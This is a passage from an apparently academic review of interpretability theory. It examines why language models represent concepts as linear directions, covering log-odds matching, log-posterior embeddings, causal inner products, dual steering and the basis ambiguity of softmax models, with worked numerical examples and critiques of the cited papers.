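Klindt and colleagues point out that these recordings break several assumptions, including normality and equal correlations. The unequal correlations alone could explain much of the pattern for joint 2. In the proof, a quadratic function of a latent variable with correlation ρ has correlation ρ². At two frames apart, this is 0.998 for joint 1, which is higher than the 0.996 for joint 2 itself. An embedding constrained only in its variances and covariances would therefore do better to store a second function of joint 1 than to store joint 2. At 16 frames apart, the quadratic function of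 joint 1 has a correlation of 0.962, slightly below the 0.963 for joint 2, and the linear map recovers joint 2 well. The regulariser should discourage embeddings that store a second function of joint 1, because a variable and its square are not jointly normal, but it enforces normality only approximately.

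## Latent concepts behind text and next-token prediction

The theorems about classifiers and contrastive pairs mostly concern continuous latent variables, such as the position of an object. The latent variables behind a text are more plausibly discrete concepts, such as whether it is in French or whether the next noun is plural. If next-token prediction recovers these concepts as directions, that would help explain why probes and steering vectors work, a question the all-or-none theorem leaves open.

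*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives informal reasons to expect models to represent features as directions. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so the simplest way for it to write a feature is to add a fixed vector, and the simplest way to read one is to take a weighted sum. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts can generalise reliably to the others only if each image's embedding is a sum of one vector per concept. Neither argument is specific to text, but three other accounts try to derive directions from next-token prediction itself.

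### Binary concepts and matching log-odds

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) assumes that a set of binary concepts lies behind the text, such as whether a person is royal and whether they are male or female. These concepts may depend on one another. Each combination of their values produces a different token, so the value of every concept can be recovered from the token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token is "king" or "queen".

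A concept is linearly encoded if changing it while holding the others fixed always moves the unembedding in the same direction. If gender is linearly encoded, for example, the unembedding difference "queen" minus "king" is a positive multiple of "woman" minus "man". Real models meet this condition only roughly. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) shows that the condition holds whenever the parallelism score, a graded measure from neuroscience, is perfect.

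Their first theorem considers contexts that leave the concept open. Suppose that in all such contexts the model gives the same log-odds κ for female against male, whatever the other concepts are. Then

f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = κ = f(x)·(g(woman) − g(man)).

The two differences have the same inner product with each of these embeddings, so they have the same projection onto their span. Independent concepts satisfy the assumption, at least where the log-odds are defined. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for example, "man" and "woman" both have a true probability of zero in this data model, so the data do not determine the odds between them.

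The theorem also tells us little about how the model encodes gender, because it removes the directions found only in contexts that reveal gender. If the two genders are equally common, κ is zero and both projections are the zero vector. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that log-odds matching leaves part of the space undetermined, and they use gradient descent to account for that part.

### The bias of gradient descent

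When a context reveals that the person is male, "queen" has a true probability of zero. A softmax can never output exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the log-odds of "king" over "queen". Jiang and colleagues study a simplified version with only two contexts, one revealing that the concept is on and the other that it is off.

If the embeddings of the two contexts stay fixed, each difference between unembeddings acts as a linear classifier that separates the two embeddings. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent on this kind of loss turns a classifier towards the direction with the largest margin. That direction depends only on the two embeddings, so all the differences become parallel.

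Suppose the embeddings are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Suppose also that "queen" minus "king" starts at (0.2, 0.5) and "woman" minus "man" starts at (−0.1, −0.7), so the two differences point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.97. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the first coordinate of each difference increases while the second shrinks toward zero. Once the first coordinates have increased by 3, the differences are about (3.2, 0.03) and (2.9, −0.04), with a cosine above 0.999.

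Jiang and colleagues prove that if the embeddings are trained too, and all the vectors start at right angles with equal lengths, the unembedding differences also become parallel to the difference between the two embeddings. Equal predictions cannot guarantee this, because the linear ambiguity changes embeddings and unembeddings differently.

The proof covers one concept at a time, but real training adjusts the same unembeddings for many concepts at once. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this problem using an example with three concepts. When they trained a model only on contexts that fix the first two, the direction for the second concept depended on the value of the first. Training on a fuller set of contexts separated the two concepts.

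The least realistic assumption is that every combination of concepts has its own token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would then allow at most 15 binary concepts, since 16 have 65,536 combinations. The gradient-descent argument also depends on contexts that give some tokens zero probability, which real contexts rarely do.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues drew random dependencies between the concepts and trained on all possible contexts. The average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, whether they compared unembeddings with each other, embeddings with each other, or unembeddings with embeddings. Linearity therefore did not require the independence that the first theorem assumes. It was also robust when they left out some contexts or combinations of concepts.

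They then tested LLaMA-2-7B on passages from French and Spanish books. They compared the average difference between the French and Spanish embeddings with the unembedding differences for 27 concepts, such as singular against plural. The unembedding differences for French–Spanish matched best, followed by those for three other language pairs, but the cosine similarities were far lower than in the simulations.

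Some of this agreement follows from accurate prediction alone. A French context raises the logits of French tokens relative to Spanish ones, so the inner product of the two average differences must be positive if the contexts and tokens are representative. The theory of gradient descent also predicts that the cosine should be close to 1, but the experiment does not support that.

### The log posterior of two concepts

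Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with any finite number of values and tokens that fit several combinations of concepts. They assume that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. Their theorem relates the embedding to the posterior p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts c given the context x. Under their conditions,

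f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) is a vector with one entry for each combination, and A and b are the same for every context.

The simplest case has two concepts, language and number, and four tokens: "cat", "cats", and the French "chat" and "chats". Each token corresponds to one combination of language and number, so its probability is the posterior probability of that combination. If the unembedding of "cat" is zero and those of the other three tokens are the standard basis vectors, the embedding's coordinates are the log-odds of those three tokens against "cat".

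| Context | cat | cats | chat | chats | Embedding | Log-odds of French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 | (1.39, 2.20, 3.58) | 2.20 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | (−2.20, −2.20, 0) | 0 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 | (−2.20, 1.61, 1.61) | 2.20 |

Taking logarithms turns evidence into vectors that add to the embedding. A clue that multiplies the odds of French over English by nine, for singular and plural alike, adds (0, 2.20, 2.20). Adding the same vector as a steering vector multiplies the odds of French by nine in every context. In the second context, this raises the probability of French from 0.5 to 0.9 and the probability of a plural from 0.5 to 0.82, because French and plural tend to go together in that context.

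Reading a concept with a linear probe is harder. In the first context, language and number are independent, and the second coordinate is exactly the log-odds of French. In the second context, the same coordinate is −2.20 although French and English are equally likely. Adding the second and third coordinates, subtracting the first, and halving the result gives the correct log-odds in both contexts, but in the third context it gives 2.71 instead of 2.20. No linear probe gives the right log-odds in every context, because the probability of French is a sum over two combinations and the logarithm of a sum is not linear in the separate logarithms. A probe may still classify most contexts correctly.

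Liu and colleagues try to get from combinations of concepts to single concepts by assuming that the context almost determines all of them. The KL divergence between the posterior and the product of the posteriors for each concept then tends to zero. They conclude that the logarithms of the posterior and the product are nearly equal too. This doesn't follow, as the models with swapped clusters showed. Suppose one combination has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. The product underestimates the probability of the combination in which both concepts differ from the likely one by a factor of 25. If the probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.0001, the divergence falls from 0.028 to 0.0007, but the factor rises to 2,500.

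### Where the approximation enters

A token such as "sheep" indicates the language but not the number. If "sheep" is equally likely for one sheep or several, its log-odds against "cat" are, up to a constant, log(1 + eᵃ), where a is the log-odds of plural against singular in English. This is not linear in a, since it rises by 0.69 as a goes from −5 to 0 and by 4.31 as a goes from 0 to 5. A perfect model therefore needs another dimension for "sheep", and its embedding is no longer linear in the log posterior.

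To handle such tokens, Liu and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which for any combination c that is compatible with the context and token gives

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

Averaging this equation over c, weighted by p(c | y), turns the first term into a weighted sum of the log posterior with fixed weights, and the second into a constant. The last term can change with the context, so it is the error. As in the softmax proof, subtracting the equation for a reference token and stacking the results for enough tokens gives the linear formula, plus whatever remains of the error.

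Liu and colleagues say that the error vanishes when the context and token together determine the concepts exactly. But if every combination of concepts has some probability given the context, the token alone must determine all the concepts, as in the example with four tokens. The exact result therefore needs almost the same assumption that Jiang and colleagues make, although Liu and colleagues present avoiding such assumptions as an advance.

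For the approximate result, they assume, among other conditions, that log p(c | x, y) is nearly the same for the chosen tokens as for the reference token. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is

log [p(y | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)].

The first part does not depend on the context. If the difference is at most δ for every combination, as the proof requires, the log-odds of the two tokens can change by at most 2δ between contexts, so they become constant as δ tends to zero. Under the diversity condition, these log-odds determine the embedding, so the embedding must also become constant unless the matrix of unembedding differences becomes nearly singular. In that case, inverting the matrix can magnify the error neglected in the proof. This is the weakest part of the account. A better approximation would use tokens that almost determine the concepts, for which the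 formula with four tokens is nearly correct.

The matrix A also loses information. It has a column for every combination of concepts and a row for every dimension of the embedding. Ten binary concepts have 1,024 combinations, more than the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. Without further structure in the posterior, the embedding cannot preserve all of the posterior's entries. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the linear map invertible in the conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am*.

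### Tests on word pairs and sparse autoencoders

In simulations with known binary concepts, Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict one observed variable from the others. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts from the network's features more accurately when there were more observed variables, which together provide more information about the concepts. This agrees with the theory, but classification accuracy does not test whether the features are linear in the log posterior.

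For language models, they used lists of word pairs for 27 concepts, such as "accept" and "accepted" or "April" and "avril". For each concept, they computed the average difference between the two words' representations and trained a linear classifier to tell the words apart. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, the classifier's weights aligned much more with the difference for the same concept than with those for other concepts. The pattern persisted when they used half the words for the differences and the rest for the classifiers. They also compared it with classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

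This is good evidence that these concepts have consistent directions, but weak evidence for the log-posterior formula. With thousands of dimensions and at most a few hundred words, a regularised linear classifier tends to point roughly along the difference between the class averages, whatever quantity the representation encodes.

They also tried to check the theorem's error term. The theorem requires ε, the probability left over after the most likely combination of concepts, to be close to zero. In place of the posterior, they used the outputs of the 27 classifiers, rescaled to sum to 1. This treats the concepts as mutually exclusive, although a word can be French, plural and lower-case at once. The 5th percentile of the resulting estimates of ε was 0.747, so about 95% of inputs had a higher value.

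Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that the error is small, because their bound on it was at most 0.086. The bound is a distance between posteriors multiplied by |log ε|, and it was small only because ε was close to 1, which makes |log ε| close to zero. At ε = 0.001, the same distance would give a bound of about 2.

The theory also suggests a test for sparse autoencoders. If a feature represents a single concept, it should be linear in that concept's log posterior. Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on the last layers of three Pythia models. For each concept, they looked for the feature that correlated best with the output of a linear probe, which they used to estimate the posterior. One autoencoder, which they designed themselves, had an extra penalty that encourages related features to vary together.

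On Pythia-2.8B, the average correlation was 0.771 for their design, 0.762 for the closest alternative, and about 0.70 for the two others. The gap between the first two was smaller than the variation between training runs. Correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.506 for things and their parts to 0.995 for pronouns and possessives. The pronoun concept had only four word pairs, so the best of 32,768 features could correlate strongly with it by chance.

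The comparison also depends on the log-posterior formula, which is the only reason to treat the probe's output as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues describe taking the exponential of each feature before comparing it with the probe's logit. A logit is already a logarithm, so the theory predicts that the feature itself matches the logit.

### What a narrow bottleneck keeps

Neither account explains why some concepts are easier to read with a linear probe than others. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* proposes an explanation that assumes a fixed dictionary of interactions, such as the interaction between French contexts and French tokens, and a representation with too few dimensions for all of them. Under these assumptions, cross-entropy training preferentially keeps the interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction.

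In the simplest case, where the interactions are orthogonal, an interaction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is. Suppose tracking the language lowers the loss by 0.1 in 30% of contexts, while tracking chess notation lowers it by 2 in 0.1% of contexts. The products are 0.03 and 0.002, so a model with room for only one would track the language, even though tracking chess notation lowers the loss more in the contexts where it applies.

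When interactions overlap, the theory identifies a subspace and no longer ranks named features. It identifies this subspace after whitening, which rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A related paper, *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026), shows why individual features are harder to recover. It studies models that score pairs of inputs with two encoders, and writes the correct score as a sum of modes, each the product of a function of one input and a function of the other. A model with d dimensions keeps the d strongest modes, but its coordinates can be mixtures of them. The theorem identifies each mode up to sign only if extra constraints decorrelate the coordinates and no two modes are equally strong. Ordinary next-token training does not impose such constraints.

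*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* reports tests on synthetic data, trained transformers and pretrained language models. In all three, the directions identified by the theory became the easiest to read linearly, and in the controlled settings they were also the most effective for steering.

The fixed dictionary is the most questionable assumption, because a deep network also learns which properties of the context to compute. The result is compatible with the earlier theorem about embeddings with too few dimensions if the nonlinearity is small or mainly affects interactions that the model does not prioritise.

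### Comparing the accounts

| Account | What is linear | What makes it linear | Obstacle to checking it on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Differences between tokens or contexts that differ in one concept | Matching log-odds and gradient descent | Few contexts differ in exactly one concept |
| Liu and colleagues | The embedding as a function of the log posterior | Matching the logarithms of the true probabilities | Nobody can observe the true posterior |
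| *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* | A subspace of interactions | A bottleneck that favours common and useful interactions | Someone has to choose the dictionary |

The third account is probably the easiest to test, because researchers can count how often a property occurs and estimate how much it helps prediction. The role of frequency has some independent support. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discusses evidence that linear representations arise from words occurring together in training data, but leaves open whether the relationship is causal. Thrampoulidis also relates the arrangement of word and context vectors to co-occurrence statistics, using a sparse plus low-rank decomposition.

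The other two are harder to check because the concepts are only assumed to exist. Copying is a particular problem for Liu and colleagues' assumption that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. If a story introduces a character called Petrova, the word "Petrova" becomes more likely later on, so the assumption would require a concept for every name that a text might repeat.

A successful probe would not show whether a model uses a concept, either. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a model may not rely on a feature that a probe can read. A more direct test would be to train language models on synthetic text with known concepts and many ambiguous tokens, then compare the embeddings with the true log posterior.

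The survey also notes that experiments consistently find stronger linear representations in middle layers than in the last one, which is a problem for explanations based on the output layer. Matching log-odds is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some features do not look like single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. By intervening on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

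A circle is compatible with the log-posterior formula. Number the days from 0 to 6, and suppose that a context points to day μ but leaves some probability for nearby days, so that

log p(day k | x) = 3 cos(2π(k − μ)/7) + constant.

If μ is Tuesday, the probability is 0.59 for Tuesday, 0.19 each for Monday and Wednesday, and less than 0.02 for each other day. The cosine of a difference splits into products of cosines and sines, so all seven log-probabilities are linear in cos(2πμ/7) and sin(2πμ/7). A model can therefore predict the day perfectly with a two-dimensional embedding on a circle. An invertible matrix could stretch the circle into an ellipse without changing the predictions.

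The theorems of Jiang and colleagues cover only binary concepts, so the circle, which represents a variable with seven values, does not contradict them either. Engels and colleagues also found these features in middle layers, where none of the softmax theorems applies. A nonlinear feature in the last layer would be evidence against a theorem's assumptions about text, since the theorem is proved.

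The circle contradicts the stronger claim that every concept has a single direction. Whether it also contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what counts as a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that one can view some nonlinear representations as linear ones with "more exotic features", which here would be the cosine and the sine. If any function of a concept counts as a feature, the hypothesis is very hard to refute.

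This distinction matters for steering. On the circle, the vector from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the vector from Friday to Saturday (their cosine is −0.90), so no fixed steering vector can move every day to the next one. Rotating by a fixed angle does this, which makes "the next day" a linear relation in the sense of Paccanaro and Hinton, even though no single direction represents it.

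## Angles, lengths and the choice of inner product

In the three-token model, the unembeddings of b and c are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. After the change of basis they are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the angle between them is 135°. Both models make identical predictions, so the predictions do not determine whether the unembeddings of b and c are perpendicular.

The table shows which claims about a model also hold in every linearly equivalent model. The last column covers the case where the matrix relating equivalent models can only be a rotation or reflection, as happens under some common training choices.

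| Claim | Any invertible matrix | Rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| A flat boundary separates two groups of embeddings | Survives | Survives |
| Predictions of a linear probe fitted without a penalty | Survive | Survive |
| Two differences are parallel | Survives | Survives |
| Dimension of a subspace | Survives | Survives |
| Effect of a steering vector, if A is applied to it too | Survives | Survives |
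| Cosine similarity and orthogonality | Change | Survive |
| Lengths, distances and nearest neighbours | Change | Survive |
| Variance along each principal component | Changes | Survives |
| Predictions of a probe with a squared penalty on its weights | Change | Survive |
| A feature lies along a coordinate axis | Changes | Changes |

(As before, parallel differences survive only within the subspace that affects predictions.)

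Replacing the embeddings f with f′ = A f, where A is invertible, preserves linear separability because the probe's weights can change to compensate. If w·f(x) + c is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones, a probe on f′ with weights A⁻ᵀ w and the same c gives every sentence the same score, because the matrices cancel just as they do in the logits. The two weight vectors generally have different lengths, so a penalty on length makes the fitted probe depend on the coordinates, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out.

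A softmax model's predictions don't determine the angle between two non-parallel representation vectors, which can take any value strictly between 0° and 180°. Let u and v be two such vectors, and let θ be any angle in that range. Since u and v are linearly independent, some invertible matrix sends u to (1, 0, 0, …) and v to (cos θ, sin θ, 0, …). Every softmax model therefore has an equivalent with the same predictions in which the angle is θ. Similarly, for any d linearly independent vectors, some invertible matrix makes them mutually perpendicular.

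This matters for interventions as well as descriptions. A common way to remove a concept is to project its direction out of the embedding, which depends on which directions count as perpendicular. The same procedure can therefore have different effects on two models that behaved identically before it. In the three-token model, removing the direction (1, 0) from f = (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), which makes a and b equally likely. In the transformed model, the matching direction is also (1, 0), and removing it from f′ = (3, 1) also leaves (0, 1). However, b's logit is then −1, so b is less likely than a.

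### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue that there is no obvious reason for the ordinary inner product to be meaningful in a language model, because the training loss depends only on probabilities, which the linear ambiguity leaves unchanged. They propose choosing an inner product that respects the structure of concepts.

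The concepts here are binary, such as male–female and English–French. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely. Male–female and English–French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English–French and English–Russian are not separable.

Each concept W has an unembedding direction γ_W, which is the shared direction of differences such as "queen" minus "king", and an embedding direction λ_W. Adding λ_W to f(x) changes W without changing the log-odds for any separable concept Z, so λ_W·γ_W is positive and λ_W·γ_Z is zero.

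A causal inner product is one under which γ_W and γ_Z are perpendicular whenever W and Z are separable. It has the form uᵀK v, where K is a symmetric positive definite matrix. The ordinary inner product of K γ_W with γ_W is therefore positive, and with every such γ_Z it is zero. If the concepts span the space, λ_W is the only direction with these properties, so K γ_W must point along it. Multiplying by K thus turns γ_W, the direction for reading a concept, into λ_W, the direction for steering it.

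Finding K directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, λ_W·g(y) and λ_Z·g(y) are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for example, says little about its gender. If C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, this means that

γ_Wᵀ K C K γ_Z = 0.

With K = C⁻¹, this becomes γ_Wᵀ C⁻¹ γ_Z = 0, which is the definition of a causal inner product. Other choices also satisfy both conditions, since d mutually separable concepts leave d positive numbers free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives C⁻¹.

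Using C⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the unembeddings, so that they vary equally in all directions, and then measuring ordinary angles. For the three-token model,

C = (1/9) × the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2),

and C⁻¹ has rows (6, 3) and (3, 6). The cosine between the shifted unembeddings of b and c is 3/6, so the angle is 60°. The transformed model gives 60° too, because the covariance matrix changes along with the unembeddings.

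### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the estimate on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has 4,096-dimensional representations and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and translations, and averaged the differences between the paired words' vectors within each concept. To avoid circularity, they compared each pair with an average that left it out. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs matched their concept's direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

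Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. Most of the exceptions were between plausibly related concepts. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the four language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters.

They also used the inner product to build steering vectors. Adding C⁻¹γ_W for gender to the embedding of "Long live the" moved "queen" from fourth to first among the predicted next words, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. Across 15 prompts, the vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" while barely changing those of "King" against "king".

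This last test repeats the orthogonality test for one pair of tokens. The steering vector changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by a multiple of the causal inner product γ_Wᵀ C⁻¹ (g(King) − g(king)). This change is the same for every prompt. Checking that λ_W·g(y) and λ_Z·g(y) are uncorrelated across the vocabulary also amounts to checking that γ_Wᵀ C⁻¹ γ_Z is zero.

In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were roughly perpendicular even under the ordinary inner product, which Park and colleagues call surprising. The causal inner product was still better in places. For example, the direction from frequent to infrequent words had large ordinary inner products with many unrelated concepts, but much smaller causal ones. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product captured the structure of the concepts, while the ordinary one did not capture it at all.

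### Derived from predictions, or chosen?

Once we choose to use C⁻¹, the model's predictions determine every angle. For example, the angle between b and c is 60° in both three-token models. But the predictions do not determine the choice of C⁻¹. We could instead call two unembedding differences perpendicular when the corresponding log-odds are uncorrelated across texts. This rule uses the covariance of the embeddings, and it also gives the same angles in every equivalent model. Under this rule, the angle between b and c is 90° if the two coordinates of f in the original three-token model are uncorrelated. Weighting tokens by frequency instead of equally would give yet another angle.

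The causal inner product depends on an added assumption about concepts, as its creators acknowledge, and part of that assumption is untestable. For any d linearly independent concept directions, some inner product makes them all perpendicular, so the existence of one is not evidence about the model. But at most 4,096 nonzero directions can be mutually perpendicular in LLaMA-2, so if language has more mutually separable concepts than that, no exact causal inner product exists. We can still test whether the particular choice C⁻¹ puts unrelated concepts closer to 90° than chance would.

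### Hierarchies, and how much orthogonality comes for free

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) represents these as vectors with a length as well as a direction, again using whitened unembeddings. In the paper's theory, all animal words have the same inner product with the vector for "animal". Moving from "animal" to "mammal" makes a word more specific without making it more of an animal, so the difference between the two vectors should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Sets of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish should form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle. The paper reports this structure in Gemma-2B for the hierarchy of nouns in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning.

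*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces much of this structure whatever the model has learned. To see why, suppose that six tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call any three of them "bleggs" and represent the category by their average. The average has an inner product of 1/3 with each blegg and also with itself, so it is perpendicular to the difference between any blegg and itself. The predicted relation holds, although the category is meaningless. (The critique uses the sum instead of the average, for which this relation fails.)

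Real vocabularies have more tokens than the representation space has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Their cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Using the original code, the critique found similar right angles and simplices for categories filled with random words, and even for an untrained, random unembedding matrix. It also found that the vectors for joy words were roughly perpendicular to those for sadness, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

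This is a strong objection to treating near-orthogonality as evidence of learned structure. It does not explain the departures from orthogonality, such as the overlap among verb forms, or the agreement among word pairs for the same concept, so those are now the better evidence. For the hierarchy results, the paper compares the cosines with a shuffled baseline, which is the right kind of control.

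*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a different explanation for the hierarchies. It predicts from word co-occurrence that the leading principal components of word2vec vectors will separate broad categories and that later components will separate finer ones. The same pattern appears in language models. On this account, the hierarchical structure is real but does not require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular. An invertible matrix can reorder principal components, so the pattern depends on which coordinates training produces as well as on the model's predictions.

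### An inner product that changes with the text

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from the predictions instead of from concepts. They measure the distance between two embeddings by the KL divergence between the predictions they produce. For a small change δ to f(x),

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ C_x δ,

where C_x is the covariance of the unembeddings when tokens are weighted by the model's probabilities for x. This gives a local inner product that every equivalent model shares, but it differs from text to text. If all tokens are equally likely, C_x is the matrix C from the causal inner product. For the text in the three-token example, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, using C_x⁻¹ in place of C⁻¹ reduces the angle between b and c from 60° to 37°.

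A similar local formula works for earlier layers if it accounts for how changes there affect the last layer. Picozzi tested it on 11 models by making small changes at three depths. The measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.00.

The geometry also gives two ways of blending texts, by averaging their embeddings or their dual coordinates. Averaging the embeddings gives each token a probability proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities. Suppose both texts give "the" a probability of 0.5, but one gives "Berlin" 0.001 and "Paris" almost all the rest, while the other swaps the two cities. Averaging their embeddings raises the probability of "the" to 0.92. To get something closer to an even mixture of the two predictions, one has to average the dual coordinates, which are the texts' probability-weighted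 average unembeddings.

Dual coordinates also address a problem with steering. Researchers often steer a model by adding a linear probe's weights w to the embedding. But embeddings and probe weights change differently under a change of basis, so the sum means different things in different models. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* instead proposes dual steering, which adds a multiple of w to the dual coordinate. Dual coordinates are averages of unembeddings, so they change with A⁻ᵀ, just as w does. The paper proves that, among all embeddings with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions.

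In the three-token model, suppose a probe for b against a has weights (1, 0), and we raise the log-odds of b against a from 2 to 3.

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Adding probe weights, original model | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Adding probe weights, transformed model | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Dual steering, either model | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Adding the probe weights takes probability away from c, which is unrelated to the concept, and the amount differs between models. Dual steering only moves probability from a to b.

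In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image-caption model, dual steering kept unrelated probabilities more stable than ordinary steering. For instance, when the target was third-person verbs, ordinary steering moved probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary steering often did well when the added vector was the difference between average embeddings. This fits the theory, because that vector changes with A like any other embedding.

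The theory assumes a probe that gives the correct concept probability everywhere, which no trained probe does. In practice, C_x is often nearly singular, so the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to C_x before inverting it. This makes the result depend somewhat on the coordinates again. Picozzi found that a similar correction gave the same steering direction in different coordinates if the added matrix was transformed along with them, but a substantially different direction if the added matrix was reset to the identity.

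*The Information Geometry of Softmax* also criticises the group's earlier reliance on log-odds. A steering vector can leave the log-odds of "King" against "king" unchanged and still reduce the probability of both. Steering can also make an unrelated token the most likely one. In a LLaMA-2 example, when the gender vector was added to "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top continuation became "her" before it became "woman". The token "her" was already in fourth place, probably as the first part of "hereditary".

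### How a normalisation layer narrows the matrix

So far A could be any invertible matrix, but many language models cannot realise every choice. LLaMA and Gemma, for example, end with RMS normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The embedding is therefore

f(x) = S u(x),

where u(x) has length 1 and S is a diagonal matrix, which we assume has no zeros on its diagonal. As x varies, u(x) stays on a sphere, and f(x) stays on an ellipsoid whose axes are the coordinate axes.

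Suppose a second model of this kind has f′(x) = S′ u′(x) and makes the same predictions. Under the diversity condition f′ = A f, so

u′(x) = Q u(x), where Q = S′⁻¹ A S.

Both u(x) and u′(x) have length 1. For every input, therefore,

u(x)ᵀ (QᵀQ − I) u(x) = 0.

The matrix in brackets is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and each input gives one linear equation for them. If d(d + 1)/2 of these equations are independent, the matrix must be zero, so QᵀQ = I and Q is a rotation or reflection.

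This argument requires much more varied inputs than the diversity condition does. In two dimensions, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, but many matrices that aren't rotations keep both at length 1. Requiring a third embedding, in another direction, to keep its length rules those matrices out. With 768 dimensions, the argument needs at least 295,296 suitable inputs instead of 768. Language models are trained on far more texts than that, but their embeddings may vary so little in some directions that the equations constrain those directions only weakly.

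GPT-2's final layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, so the vectors before the learned scale and offset lie on a sphere in a subspace with one dimension fewer. If they are varied enough that no other quadratic surface in that subspace contains them all, then by a similar argument they are determined up to a rotation or reflection of the subspace.

Under these conditions, the predictions determine ordinary angles if we first divide each embedding by the learned scales and multiply each unembedding by them. The claim that the ordinary inner product is arbitrary is therefore true of softmax models in general, but too strong for many actual language models. The raw coordinates are still arbitrary, because doubling one learned scale and halving the matching coordinate of every unembedding doesn't change any prediction.

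An angle is not necessarily meaningful just because the predictions determine it. Inside attention layers, the predictions do not even determine the angles. Attention compares a query vector with key vectors by inner products, so in a standard attention layer one can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's predictions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* notes that cosines between keys therefore depend on the particular weights. Rotary position encodings, which many recent models use, reduce this freedom but do not remove it. One published method uses such cosines to decide which keys to delete from memory, so it could delete different keys in two equivalent models.

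### How a penalty on size narrows it

Training often penalises large vectors, which can also restrict A. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared lengths of all embeddings and unembeddings. Let F be the sum of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over inputs and G the sum of g(y)g(y)ᵀ over labels, and assume both are invertible. Changing the basis by A gives a penalty of

trace(P F) + trace(P⁻¹ G), where P = AᵀA.

This is a strictly convex function of P, so exactly one P minimises it. If A and A₂ both give that P, then A₂ = R A for some rotation or reflection R, so the penalty leaves no other freedom in A. At the minimum F equals G, so in every direction the embeddings are as spread out as the unembeddings. Weight decay in a language model has a less direct effect, because it penalises weights, and the embeddings are outputs of a deep network.

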